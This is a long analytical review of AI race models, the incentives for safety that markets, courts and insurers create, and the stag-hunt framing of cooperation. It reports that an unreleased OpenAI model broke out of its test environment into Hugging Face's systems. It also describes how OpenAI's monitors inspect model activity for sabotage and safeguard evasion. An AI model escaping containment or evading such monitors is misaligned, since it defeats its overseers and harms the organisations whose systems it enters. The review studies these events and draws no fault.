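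The evidence that laggards take more risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both participants had just played Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely significant when the analysis accounted for each person's first move (*p* = 0.048) and not significant when it didn't (*p* = 0.113). After participants had played Unsafe themselves, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with those who were ahead more likely to play Unsafe again. A simpler analysis that pooled all these situations found no clear tendency for laggards to take more risks.

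The experiment offers some support for the 2013 model's idea that weaker teams take greater risks, and stronger support for the idea that people respond to a rival's carelessness by being careless themselves. Many participants began with Unsafe and then reacted to what their rival did, a behaviour the 2019 model had left out. When Fernández Domingos and Han added a strategy of this kind to an evolutionary model, the strategy did well at intermediate risk, while starting safe did best at 90% risk. It is uncertain how far these results apply to companies, because companies have much more at stake than £2 and can put other people at risk.

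### Which incentives make developers race

The models so far include a prize for winning but do not separate its effect from the effects of other reasons to hurry. Gan tries to separate them for three developers during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements.

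If developers spend less of their computing power on capability research, the period lasts longer and safety research has more time to reduce the danger. Gan measures the value of another month of delay by how much it reduces the cumulative hazard, *H*. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), which is close to *H* when *H* is small.

Consider one of *N* developers deciding whether to arrive a month sooner. If this adds *V* to the total hazard when all of them do it, one developer's haste adds *V*/*N*. In return the developer gains *r*, because it gets its payoff sooner, and κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, because it is more likely to win the prize. Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of what all the developers stand to gain. Setting cost equal to gain and multiplying by *N* gives

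*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

A developer won't slow down further once another month would reduce the hazard by less than this. A common rule giving every developer the same research share leaves their relative positions unchanged, so nobody's odds of winning improve. The rule also accounts for all of the hazard, so it keeps slowing them until *V* = *r*.

With *r* = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, three competing developers accept another month of delay only if it reduces the hazard by about 8.3 percentage points. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25 points is enough. Of the 8.3 points, 0.25 come from discounting, 0.5 from each developer ignoring the danger to the others, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

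The last number is a residual. Gan assumes that racing developers put half their computing power into capability research and chooses κ to match that assumption. The 7.5 points are what the contest would have to contribute to explain that speed, so they are not evidence that it actually does.

Gan also removes each cause of racing and calculates what happens to the risk:

| | Computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
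|---|---|---|
| Developers race | 50% | 75% |
| Arriving early no longer helps win the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| Each developer bears all the danger it adds, but the contest remains | 3.1% | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule if it is done first, but only the remaining 39% if each developer already bears all the danger it adds. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A developer that ignores two thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to every benefit of speed, including a better chance at the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's share falls to 44%, and the hazard externality becomes the larger cause.

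The common rule nearly stops capability research and extends the period to 69 months. If the rule could delay arrival by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%, so much of its benefit in the model requires a delay of several years.

Gan finds that the race also slows if every developer publishes its capability findings immediately. No developer can then get ahead, and each one's research makes everyone's systems more dangerous. This removes both causes of racing, so developers choose the same pace as under the common rule. The result is consistent with the 2013 finding that knowing rivals' capabilities can be dangerous, because teams in the 2013 model learn who is ahead but cannot use each other's discoveries. In practice, companies would publish late or keep some work private, and competitors abroad could use what they published.

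### What the model implies for the White House accord

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which sets no limit on speed. He supposes that the accord's audits lead every developer to raise the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5% to 25%. In the model, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4.1%.

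Part of the difference arises because developers respond to the extra safety by racing faster. They raise capability research from 50% of their computing power to 75%, using all that remains and leaving none for customers. Developers in the model lose nothing by giving up income from customers, because it does not count in their payoff. A company that needed that income would probably not shift so much computing power to research.

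By this calculation, the accord could reduce the danger considerably without slowing the race. The 25% share is an assumption about what audits might achieve, and Gan does not model how well they work. The calculation also leaves out the effect on speed if a bad audit led a company to delay a system.

### When companies can slow down together

Gan's developers choose one research share for the whole period, so they cannot respond if a rival speeds up or slows down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two companies change speed at any time, from a complete pause to a maximum of 1. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, *g*, less than 1. A disaster that ends both companies' profits can happen, at a rate λ, only while the more advanced company is beyond what safety knowledge can handle.

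A company's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Suppose both companies are level and exactly as advanced as safety allows. They can race, or they can pace themselves by advancing at speed *g*. If λ is constant, there are three possibilities:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the extra profits from racing outweigh the danger, and the companies cannot keep to a safe pace.
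- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival continues to race. Permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is.
- Between these values, both racing and pacing are equilibria.

The upper limit contains α instead of α − β because a leader that slows down alone gives up its own growth without reducing its rival's.

With *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If λ is 0.9 and the discount rate is 3, each company's future profits are worth 0.40 times its initial profit rate when both pace themselves and about 0.34 times when both race. Both would rather pace themselves, but they will race if each expects the other to. Unlike the teams in the 2013 model, each company can respond if the other speeds up, and the prospect of losing the other's restraint can keep both at a safe pace.

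Secrecy weakens this threat, because a company that can race unnoticed for a time *L* gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. In the example, keeping to the safe pace is worth 0.40, while cheating is worth about 0.34 if the rival notices at once and 0.42 if it never does. Cheating is therefore the better choice if the rival takes long enough to notice. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten this delay. Companies will race however open they are if λ is below the lower limit, and they can keep to a safe pace even with long delays if it is above the upper limit.

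### Why companies might race even if they expect to lose by it

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are less optimistic that danger will restrain a race. In their model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. If the market is larger than a certain size, companies keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative for them. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win. The 2013 model could not produce this result because it assumes that somebody builds the AI.

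This seems to conflict with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that a high enough risk rules out permanent racing. In their model, though, the danger depends on the most advanced system, so the leader can reduce it by pausing. A company that drops out of a crowded race gains much less safety because the others keep racing.

In all these models that vary the number of competitors, as in the 2013 model, adding competitors usually makes the race more dangerous, though the reasons differ. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hold the industry's total resources fixed and find that splitting them among more companies moves resources from safety to speed. Gan gives each new developer its own computing power. In his main calculation, two developers put 11% of their computing power into capability research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four put in 95% and face an 81% chance.

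The effect of limiting computing power is less clear. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more dangerous depends on the size of the market. With few companies, extra resources can make AGI safer because the companies can put more into safety as well as speed, so a limit on computing power could make AGI more dangerous.

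The 2026 models also differ on what one cautious company can achieve. According to UChicago News, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* predicts that rivals will slow down if a company convincingly commits itself to caution, which can leave all of them better off. In Gan's model with *N* developers, rivals match a small slowdown with one of their own only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each developer keeps without winning it. With two developers this is always true, but with three the prize must be more than three times that amount, and with four more than eight times. If one of his three developers almost stops capability research, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction from applying the same limit to all three.

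## OpenAI's 2019 analysis of whether markets reward safety

Whoever builds a race model chooses how likely a disaster is and how much a careless developer loses. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell and colleagues asked where such losses come from when companies sell real products, and whether they are large enough in AI to discourage carelessness.

Three researchers then at OpenAI published the paper in July 2019. A shorter version for general readers, OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), is credited to Askell, Brundage and their colleague Jack Clark. The first half of the paper argues that AI companies have the same reasons to make safe products as other companies do, but that those reasons seem weaker. It also argues that competition weakens them further, so companies may end up taking more risk than they themselves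 would like.

The paper calls development responsible if most people would tolerate the risk of harm and the evidence for the estimate of that risk is good enough. A company that releases an untested system has therefore acted irresponsibly even if the system turns out to be harmless.

### How a market can pay for safety

The argument starts from a standard result in the economics of product safety. Suppose a company and its customers both know how safe its product is, with customers learning this either before they buy or from the accidents that follow. Customers who care about safety will refuse a dangerous product or pay less for it. OpenAI's summary gives the example of a car without working brakes, which nobody would pay much for. Accidents also damage the company's reputation, lead to lawsuits and may prompt governments to impose burdensome rules. A company that expects to deal with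 the same customers and regulators for years will spend money to avoid these losses.

In a hypothetical example, a test costs a company £10 million and would remove a 5% chance of an accident that would cost its customers £400 million. The test prevents £20 million of expected harm, so it is worth doing. If customers know about the risk, they will pay £20 million less in total for the untested product, so the company runs the test. If they can't tell a tested product from an untested one, they pay the same for both, and the company saves £10 million by skipping the test.

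Liability law can restore the incentive. A company that must compensate its customers in full expects to pay £20 million if it skips the test. But if customers recover only 40% of their losses, it expects to pay £8 million, and skipping the test is again cheaper.

Competition matters because testing takes time. If the delay would also lose the company £15 million of business to a rival, the test would cost it a total of £25 million, and the company would make more money by skipping it, even if it had to compensate fully for any harm. The test would still be worthwhile for society, because most of the £15 million would go to another company. So markets can reward safety but still provide too little of it when companies are racing.

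A regulator can change companies' incentives by banning untested products or fining companies that sell them. Companies sometimes benefit from regulation too. According to OpenAI's summary, airlines gain commercially from governments' vigilance about safety and their detailed investigation of every incident.

### Five reasons why AI may be different

Buyers of AI systems usually know little about how likely those systems are to cause harm. They cannot check neural networks for themselves, just as they cannot check aviation software, and even specialists find the networks' decisions hard to explain. If buyers waited to see which products cause accidents, people would be hurt in the meantime, and some of the harm might be irreversible. Sellers can also exploit this ignorance. In one hypothetical case in OpenAI's summary, a company sells drone software with a popular feature that explains the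 software's decisions. The company knows the explanations are misleading and serve mainly to reassure, but regulators lack the expertise to notice.

Developers and regulators may not know how dangerous a system is either. Nobody can test every input, so an overconfident developer may release a dangerous system in good faith, and a regulator may be too strict or too lenient. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Stronger financial incentives might not have prevented this, because a company cannot account for a danger it does not expect.

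Another reason is harm to outsiders, the externality described earlier. If AI gradually makes people trust online sources less, a court would find it hard to hold any one company responsible. Future generations can't sue a company or stop buying from it. Askell and colleagues also discuss facial recognition. Safeguards against its misuse cost money that a company may never earn back if it isn't liable for misuse, so in 2018 Microsoft called for a law requiring companies to take such precautions.

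Regulation could fill these gaps, but Askell and colleagues thought good AI regulation would be hard to write. Regulators would need a detailed understanding of the technology, and poorly designed rules can discourage innovation or increase the danger. AI companies can also move abroad fairly easily, which may lead countries to compete over their rules, although such competition sometimes makes rules stricter. Speed is another difficulty, because AI systems can act much faster than people can respond, as trading algorithms have done in sudden market crashes.

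Very rapid progress could leave customers and courts with little influence over a developer. If one system put its developer many years ahead of everyone else, the developer might gain more by using it to undermine competitors or seize resources than by selling it. Liability works only if the accident is not catastrophic, the law keeps up with the technology, and courts can enforce their judgments against the company. Askell and colleagues concluded that in this case precautions before release, such as international oversight, might work better than penalties afterwards.

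### Why drug makers do not race to the bottom

Some of these problems also exist in medicine. Patients cannot judge the safety of a new drug for themselves, and getting to market early is valuable. If competition leads companies to cut back on safety, it should have the same effect on drug makers.

The paper argues that companies in older industries bear more of the cost of their failures. Government regulation, the industry's own rules, liability and customers' choices together set a minimum level of safety that regulators and customers generally find acceptable. Drug makers can still race each other to market, but they cannot profitably fall far below that minimum.

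Askell and colleagues called this the most plausible explanation but did not test it. They also allowed that trying to build a large lead may not be the best way to win a technological race, or that some unidentified factor may discourage companies from cutting safety. Either might also keep AI companies from cutting safety. But they pointed out that people had raised similar worries about haste in the use of nanotechnology in food, which suggests the problem may be common in new industries.

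An industry's own safety rules may not be enough without government enforcement. The paper contrasts Responsible Care, a programme run by the American chemical industry, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants and is generally considered more successful. This may be because the nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the programme and punish violations.

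The paper's two main caveats make its picture of AI less bleak. If being first brings little advantage, a delay costs little, and the £15 million in the example above shrinks towards zero. Companies also have motives besides profit, such as their staff's concern about how their products affect people, and Askell and colleagues thought these would rarely push against safety. They did not describe how treating companies as purely profit-driven could be self-fulfilling, but one possibility is that an executive who hears that rivals care only about money will expect them to cut safety, and may then cut it first.

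### What customers and courts reward

A business that uses AI to write software or answer customers will notice if the system keeps making mistakes, and it can switch suppliers. This gives developers a commercial reason to make their systems reliable, much as the commenter in *ai arms race* argued. But customers reward only what they can observe, and much of a system's safety is hard to see from outside.

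In October 2026 eight American states sued OpenAI, following Florida in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe the main accusation as false advertising. OpenAI allegedly told parents and other users that its products were safe when they were harmful. The alleged harms include encouraging suicide and violence, giving dangerous medical advice and feeding delusions. If the states are right about the advertising, OpenAI evidently thought customers wanted safety. The states would also have shown that a company can be rewarded for safety without providing it, because parents can't easily check whether a product is safe.

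Private lawsuits put more direct pressure on how OpenAI designs its products. According to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), a San Francisco court ordered in February 2026 that twelve cases against the company proceed together. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous and that it reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves. Four more people or families sued in the same city in October. The Florida Attorney General also named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant, alleging that he personally directed ChatGPT's safety policies. Personal liability could matter a great deal, since an executive may otherwise leave the company before it has to pay for his decisions.

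These cases bring OpenAI legal fees and bad publicity whatever their outcome, but it is still unclear whether they will make carelessness expensive. In December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the San Francisco families as still learning whether the law could hold the company responsible. The lawsuits also came only after the deaths and injuries had happened. Askell and colleagues saw this weakness in waiting for accidents to reveal which products are unsafe.

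The states' complaints also contain evidence of the opposite, that the market erodes safety. The states accuse OpenAI of hurrying from one release to the next without enough testing, and of breaking a promise to devote more of its computing power to safety research. In April 2025, *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) had already reported similar accusations that the company had lowered its standards, and had linked changes in its safety policy to growing commercial pressure.

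The states still have to prove their accusations in court. Even if they do, poor testing would not by itself show that competition was to blame. A company without rivals might also test too little if its customers could not tell a well-tested product from a poorly tested one. Blaming the race would require evidence that OpenAI shortened its tests because it feared a competitor would release first.

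### Why insurers are mostly excluding AI

Insurance could reward safety before any accident happens. If insurers charged less to cover safer systems, companies that built or used them would save money every year. Insurers would first need a way to tell which systems were safer.

In 2026 many insurers excluded AI from their policies. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, counted 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force in August. No product from a state-licensed insurer replaced the lost cover. Other policies do not mention AI, and Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports a warning that this could lead to disputes over claims. By November the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t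 covered for AI*.

Businesses of all kinds, such as building contractors, hold these policies, and most of them use AI without developing it. A business that knows it has no cover has more to lose from a faulty system, so it should be willing to pay more for a reliable one or ask the developer to accept liability. But Lucas reports that most clients have not checked their cover, and a business that wrongly believes it is insured will do neither.

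A blanket exclusion also gives careful developers no advantage over careless ones, because it makes every AI system riskier to use and may reduce demand for all of them. Insurers would reward safety only if they offered cover again at prices that depended on the system. Their withdrawal of cover so far fits the paper's argument that nobody can measure the risks of these systems well, although insurers might also exclude a risk because they had never meant to cover it.

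### Harm to people who are not customers

People who don't use a company's product cannot punish it by taking their business elsewhere, so they depend on courts and regulators. Stein-Erik Soelberg, who used ChatGPT, killed his mother and then himself. According to the Daily Journal (2026), a lawsuit in state court is about whether ChatGPT contributed to his mother's death, and a separate federal lawsuit is about whether it contributed to his own. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the federal case while the state case went ahead. Both suits make similar claims, including negligence and strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. If the state case succeeds, developers will have to consider harm to people who never used their products.

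A woman has sued OpenAI over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. Cases like this are difficult because another person's decision comes between the product and the harm. If courts accept OpenAI's argument, developers will have little financial reason to prevent such harm unless customers or regulators object.

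A catastrophe raises a further problem, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth £100 billion builds a system with a 1% chance of causing £1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is £10 billion, but the company can lose at most £100 billion, so its own expected loss is £1 billion. It has a financial reason to spend only up to £1 billion on removing the danger, although spending up to £10 billion would be worthwhile for everyone. Courts that always ordered full compensation would not solve this problem, and neither would insurance, because the harm could be more than any insurer could pay.

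People might try to sue before a catastrophe, but Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* found lawyers doubtful that this would work. That leaves mainly regulation and the company's own wish to avoid disaster. A company does have reason to avoid one, since a large enough disaster would also hurt the company, its staff and its customers. But as in Gan's model, a company that thinks only of its own losses gives the danger too little weight.

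The paper's optimistic conclusions about markets therefore apply best to failures that customers can see and trace to a product. The race models are mostly about disasters that affect everyone, which customers, courts and insurers do least to discourage. A developer could respond well to its customers and still take too great a risk of catastrophe.

### What monitoring costs

Most discussions of the cost of safety, including the 2019 paper, give no figures. OpenAI published one in August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach had led it to pause some training and extend its monitoring. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the compute used for monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Inference compute is the computing power a model uses to produce its output, as opposed to the power used to train it.

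The monitoring starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the model's actions and reasoning for signs of theft, sabotage or attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. OpenAI requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and for tests of its more capable models whenever these involve tools. For Astra, its most capable model at the time, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools.

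Constantin describes the overhead as "a fifth of the machine", but the 20% applies only to the monitored inference. If a quarter of a developer's computing power goes to such inference, monitoring requires another 5% of the total, as much as Gan's baseline allows for all safety research. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not disclose how much of its computing power it monitors, so outsiders cannot calculate the real share. OpenAI also says the overhead varies substantially between tasks.

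For work that consists entirely of monitored inference, a developer with a fixed amount of computing power would get a sixth less done. A rival without monitoring would therefore be 1.2 times as fast, compared with the factor of 1.5 used earlier for *To regulate or not*. Putting 1.2 into that model's formulas gives thresholds of about 0.17 and 0.72 for the risk of disaster. Between these values, developers would be better off if all of them kept the monitoring, but careless ones would still take over most of the population. A small speed advantage is enough to cause this because the faster developer wins the whole prize.

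Real races are rarely so close that a month decides the outcome, and monitoring also benefits the developer, for example by catching a model that damages the developer's systems. But the 20% is only part of what safety requires. OpenAI says that stronger security in its research environments took substantial engineering work and caused great cost and delay, though it gives no figures.

A spokesperson said that OpenAI would not pass the cost of monitoring on to customers because the monitoring relates to internal research, The Next Web reports. OpenAI does not expect to make a profit until at least 2030, but it may still have commercial reasons to pay for this safety work. The states' lawsuits cite the Hugging Face breach, and Iowa's includes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, so even an accident inside a research project can create legal risk.

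A few days earlier, Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, had argued that its own safeguards were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought OpenAI's effort looked genuine. He said that how long it lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify that a model is behaving as intended.

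## Whether AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer does best by ending its funding for safety work, such as OpenAI's monitoring, whatever its rivals do. Askell and colleagues thought that AI companies might instead be in a stag hunt, where a developer does best by cooperating if its rivals cooperate too, so its decision depends on what it expects them to do. They wrote out a general game that can take either form and used it to work out what would make companies more willing to cooperate.

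### How much trust is enough

Call a developer's payoff *a* if both developers cooperate, *b* if it alone cooperates, *c* if it alone defects and *d* if both defect.

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | *a* | *b* |
| Defect | *c* | *d* |

Let *p* be the probability that the developer gives to its rival cooperating. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, and defecting has one of *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*. Cooperating is better if

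*p*(*a* − *c*) > (1 − *p*)(*d* − *b*).

The left side is what the developer gains by cooperating with a cooperative rival, multiplied by the chance of having one. The right side is what it loses by cooperating alone, multiplied by the chance of that. If *a* is greater than *c* and *d* is greater than *b*, solving for *p* gives

*p* > (*d* − *b*)/[(*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*)].

The expression on the right is the trust threshold, the lowest probability of a rival's cooperation at which cooperating is the better choice.

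In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 4 and *d* = 1. Because *a* − *c* is negative, no amount of trust is enough to make cooperation the better choice. If a fine for skipping tests cuts *c* from 4 to 2, the game becomes a stag hunt with a threshold of 1/(1 + 1), or 1/2. If customers also become more loyal to careful companies, so that *b* rises from 0 to 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.5/(1 + 0.5), or 1/3.

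A stag hunt has two Nash equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, because each developer does best by doing what it expects its rival to do. Suppose cooperating is the better choice only when the chance that the rival will cooperate is above a threshold of 1/2. If each developer puts that chance at 40%, both defect and get a payoff of 1 instead of the 3 they would get by both cooperating. With a threshold of 1/3, the same estimates would lead both to cooperate.

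### Five ways to make cooperation easier

Askell and colleagues named five factors that favour cooperation, one for each term in the inequality. The examples here are illustrations.

| Factor | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High Trust | *p* rises | A rival lets outsiders see its safety tests |
| Shared Upside | *a* rises | Safer systems win the whole industry more customers |
| Low Exposure | *b* rises | A careful company loses few customers while it finishes testing |
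| Low Advantage | *c* falls | A company that skips tests has to pay a fine |
| Shared Downside | *d* falls | Accidents at several companies lead to burdensome rules for all |

A footnote in the paper appears to swap *b* and *c*. With the two swapped, a larger reward for defecting alone would be a reason to cooperate. The directions in the table follow from the inequality.

The factors have different effects. In a prisoner's dilemma, trust can lead a developer to cooperate only once *a* is greater than *c*, so the reward for mutual cooperation has to rise or the reward for defecting alone has to fall. Making mutual defection worse does not have this effect. If *d* falls from 1 to −1 and the other payoffs stay at 3, 0 and 4, the game becomes chicken, in which each developer does best by doing the opposite of its rival. A developer would then cooperate only if it thought its rival would probably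 defect, so greater trust would make it less willing to cooperate. Warning companies that a race would be ruinous could therefore encourage each to press on and wait for the other to give way.

Once *a* is greater than *c*, every factor helps. In the stag hunt with a threshold of 1/2, for example, either cutting *d* from 1 to 0.5 or raising *b* to 0.5 lowers the threshold to 1/3.

Payoffs and trust also affect each other. A developer that learns of a new fine for careless rivals has more reason to expect them to be careful, so *p* rises as *c* falls. Distrust can also build up as each side reacts to the other's suspicion. Askell and colleagues cite the political scientist Robert Axelrod's finding that some forgiveness is useful, because a single mistake or misunderstanding can otherwise start such a spiral. Such mistakes are quite likely in AI. A company may defect unintentionally because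 it does not foresee the effects of spending very little on safety, and an agreement may be too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has broken it.

### Four strategies, starting with false beliefs

Askell and colleagues proposed four strategies for companies and others who want more cooperation, and linked each to the factors it could affect:

- Promote accurate beliefs about the opportunities for cooperation (all five factors).
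- Work together on shared research and engineering problems (all five).
- Open more of AI development to oversight (High Trust, Low Exposure and Low Advantage, and also Shared Downside if companies open up gradually).
- Reward high safety standards and penalise low ones (all five).

Correcting false beliefs could be the easiest of these, because beliefs alone can change the game, as the earlier example of race talk showed. Askell and colleagues mention believing that developers can safely ignore safety and security risks, and overestimating how much companies' interests conflict. They also warn against caring too much about relative gains, meaning how well a company does compared with its rival.

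This last attitude can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that in the stag hunt above, *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 2 and *d* = 1, but each developer subtracts half of its rival's payoff from its own. Mutual cooperation is then worth 1.5 to each developer and defecting alone is worth 2, so each does better by defecting even if the other cooperates. If they subtract all of the rival's payoff, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both worth 0, so they see no reason to cooperate.

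Besides worrying about safety itself, each company may also need to know that the others worry, and that they know it does. Askell and colleagues thought public statements could help, especially between countries with different languages and cultures, where each side could easily miss the other's concern. They gave the example of the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, whose many signatories committed to avoiding an arms race.

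This strategy works only if the true payoffs favour cooperation more than people believe. If a company really would gain by defecting against a careful rival, accurate information will only confirm that it should. Much of the later debate has therefore been about the true payoffs.

### From hunters to states

The stag hunt comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who in 1755 described a group of hunters who can catch a deer only if each keeps to his post. A hunter who sees a hare may run after it and leave the others with nothing. In the modern version, every hunter would rather have a share of the deer than a hare, but is better off chasing a hare if another hunter is about to leave.

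The political scientist Robert Jervis applied the stag hunt to states in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Two states that would both prefer to disarm may still arm because each fears the other. Jervis's list of what makes cooperation more likely covers the same four payoffs and expectation about the other side as the five factors Askell and colleagues listed in 2019. Askell and colleagues took their idea of trust, which is confidence that others will reciprocate cooperation, from Andrew Kydd's work on mistrust between states. The philosopher Brian Skyrms argued in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (2004) that the stag hunt deserved much of the attention that social contract theorists had given to the prisoner's dilemma.

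These writers disagree less about the mathematics than about which problems the stag hunt describes. The same disagreement arises over AI. Someone who thinks developers are in a prisoner's dilemma will look for ways to punish defectors, while someone who thinks they are in a stag hunt will look for ways to reassure developers that others will cooperate.

### Whether racing pays at all

People who say racing is unavoidable usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes two of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms control agreement would be very unstable because being months behind could mean being left behind for good. The commentator Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that nuclear deterrence offers no model for AI. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them,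 and can fire back if attacked. In his view, building a superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would be the same act as using it, so a country that held back could not retaliate.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, questioned whether a developer has any reason to build an AI system that would probably destroy everyone, including its makers. She pointed out that people tend to picture coordination as cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, where every party is constantly tempted to defect, but much coordination is easier than that. Almost nobody eats sand, and no treaty is needed to prevent it, because nearly everyone understands that eating sand would do them no good. Likewise, not building such an AI system is in each developer's own interest, and each developer only has to understand this.

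Grace also listed valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution. Countries barely pursue human cloning or the genetic modification of people, even though both might make them more competitive and no explicit agreement between them forbids either. These cases show that a commercial or national advantage doesn't always lead to a race. They are weaker evidence about AI, because few governments have believed that a rival with a cloning programme could dominate them. Grace allowed that developers might build dangerous AI by mistake, or because the people in charge would benefit before the harm occurred. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she wrote that "going fast is not clearly good, even selfishly", and acknowledged that this sounds odd when companies say they are racing.

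Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, begin with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume and revise them one argument at a time. They write mainly about states. In the letters used above, their numbers are as follows:

| Argument | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 0 | 4 | 2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| A race is more dangerous than it looks | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
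| Winning brings less than it seems to | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | Borderline |
| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | Stag hunt |

They argue that making AI follow its makers' intentions would address only one of several risks. Others include misuse, a preventive war by a state that fears losing the race, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems. A race also leaves less time for safety research. If development is twice as fast, researchers can use each generation of systems for only half as long before a more capable one replaces it.

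They doubt the value of winning because dominating a rival could require a very large lead in AI. Rivals could reduce that lead by stealing the leader's model, training their own on its outputs or sabotaging the project.

These two arguments alone do not make the game a stag hunt, because when *a* and *c* are both 3, racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. The game becomes a stag hunt only with the last step, in which mutual restraint becomes more valuable because states can work together on safety research, preventing misuse and checking each other's compliance. Someone who doubts that rivals would cooperate in any of these ways could accept the rest of the argument and still see little reason to hold back.

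Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have relied less on that step. In their argument about danger, they lower only *d*, the payoff if both sides race. But a state that races alone also risks disaster, and accounting for this would lower *c* as well. They also warn that only the order of their numbers matters, so the table can show that a game is a stag hunt but not how much trust it requires.

### How the risk of disaster decides the game

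In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between ordinary development and faster development with less effort put into reducing risk. The country that builds AGI first gets a prize, *F*, and the other gets a smaller one, *S*. If one or both countries accelerate, both incur a loss, *K*, which represents the risk of catastrophe. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates still builds AGI first with probability *x*, which is less than 1/2.

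Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 1/2 to 1 − *x*. This is worth

*G* = (1/2 − *x*)(*F* − *S*),

but it also brings the cost *K*. If the rival is already accelerating, both countries will bear *K* anyway, so accelerating gains *G* at no further cost. Each country therefore always prefers to accelerate against an accelerating rival. Against a cautious one, it prefers to accelerate only if *G* is greater than *K*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if *G* is greater than *K* and a stag hunt if *G* is less than *K*, although the paper's title mentions only the prisoner's dilemma.

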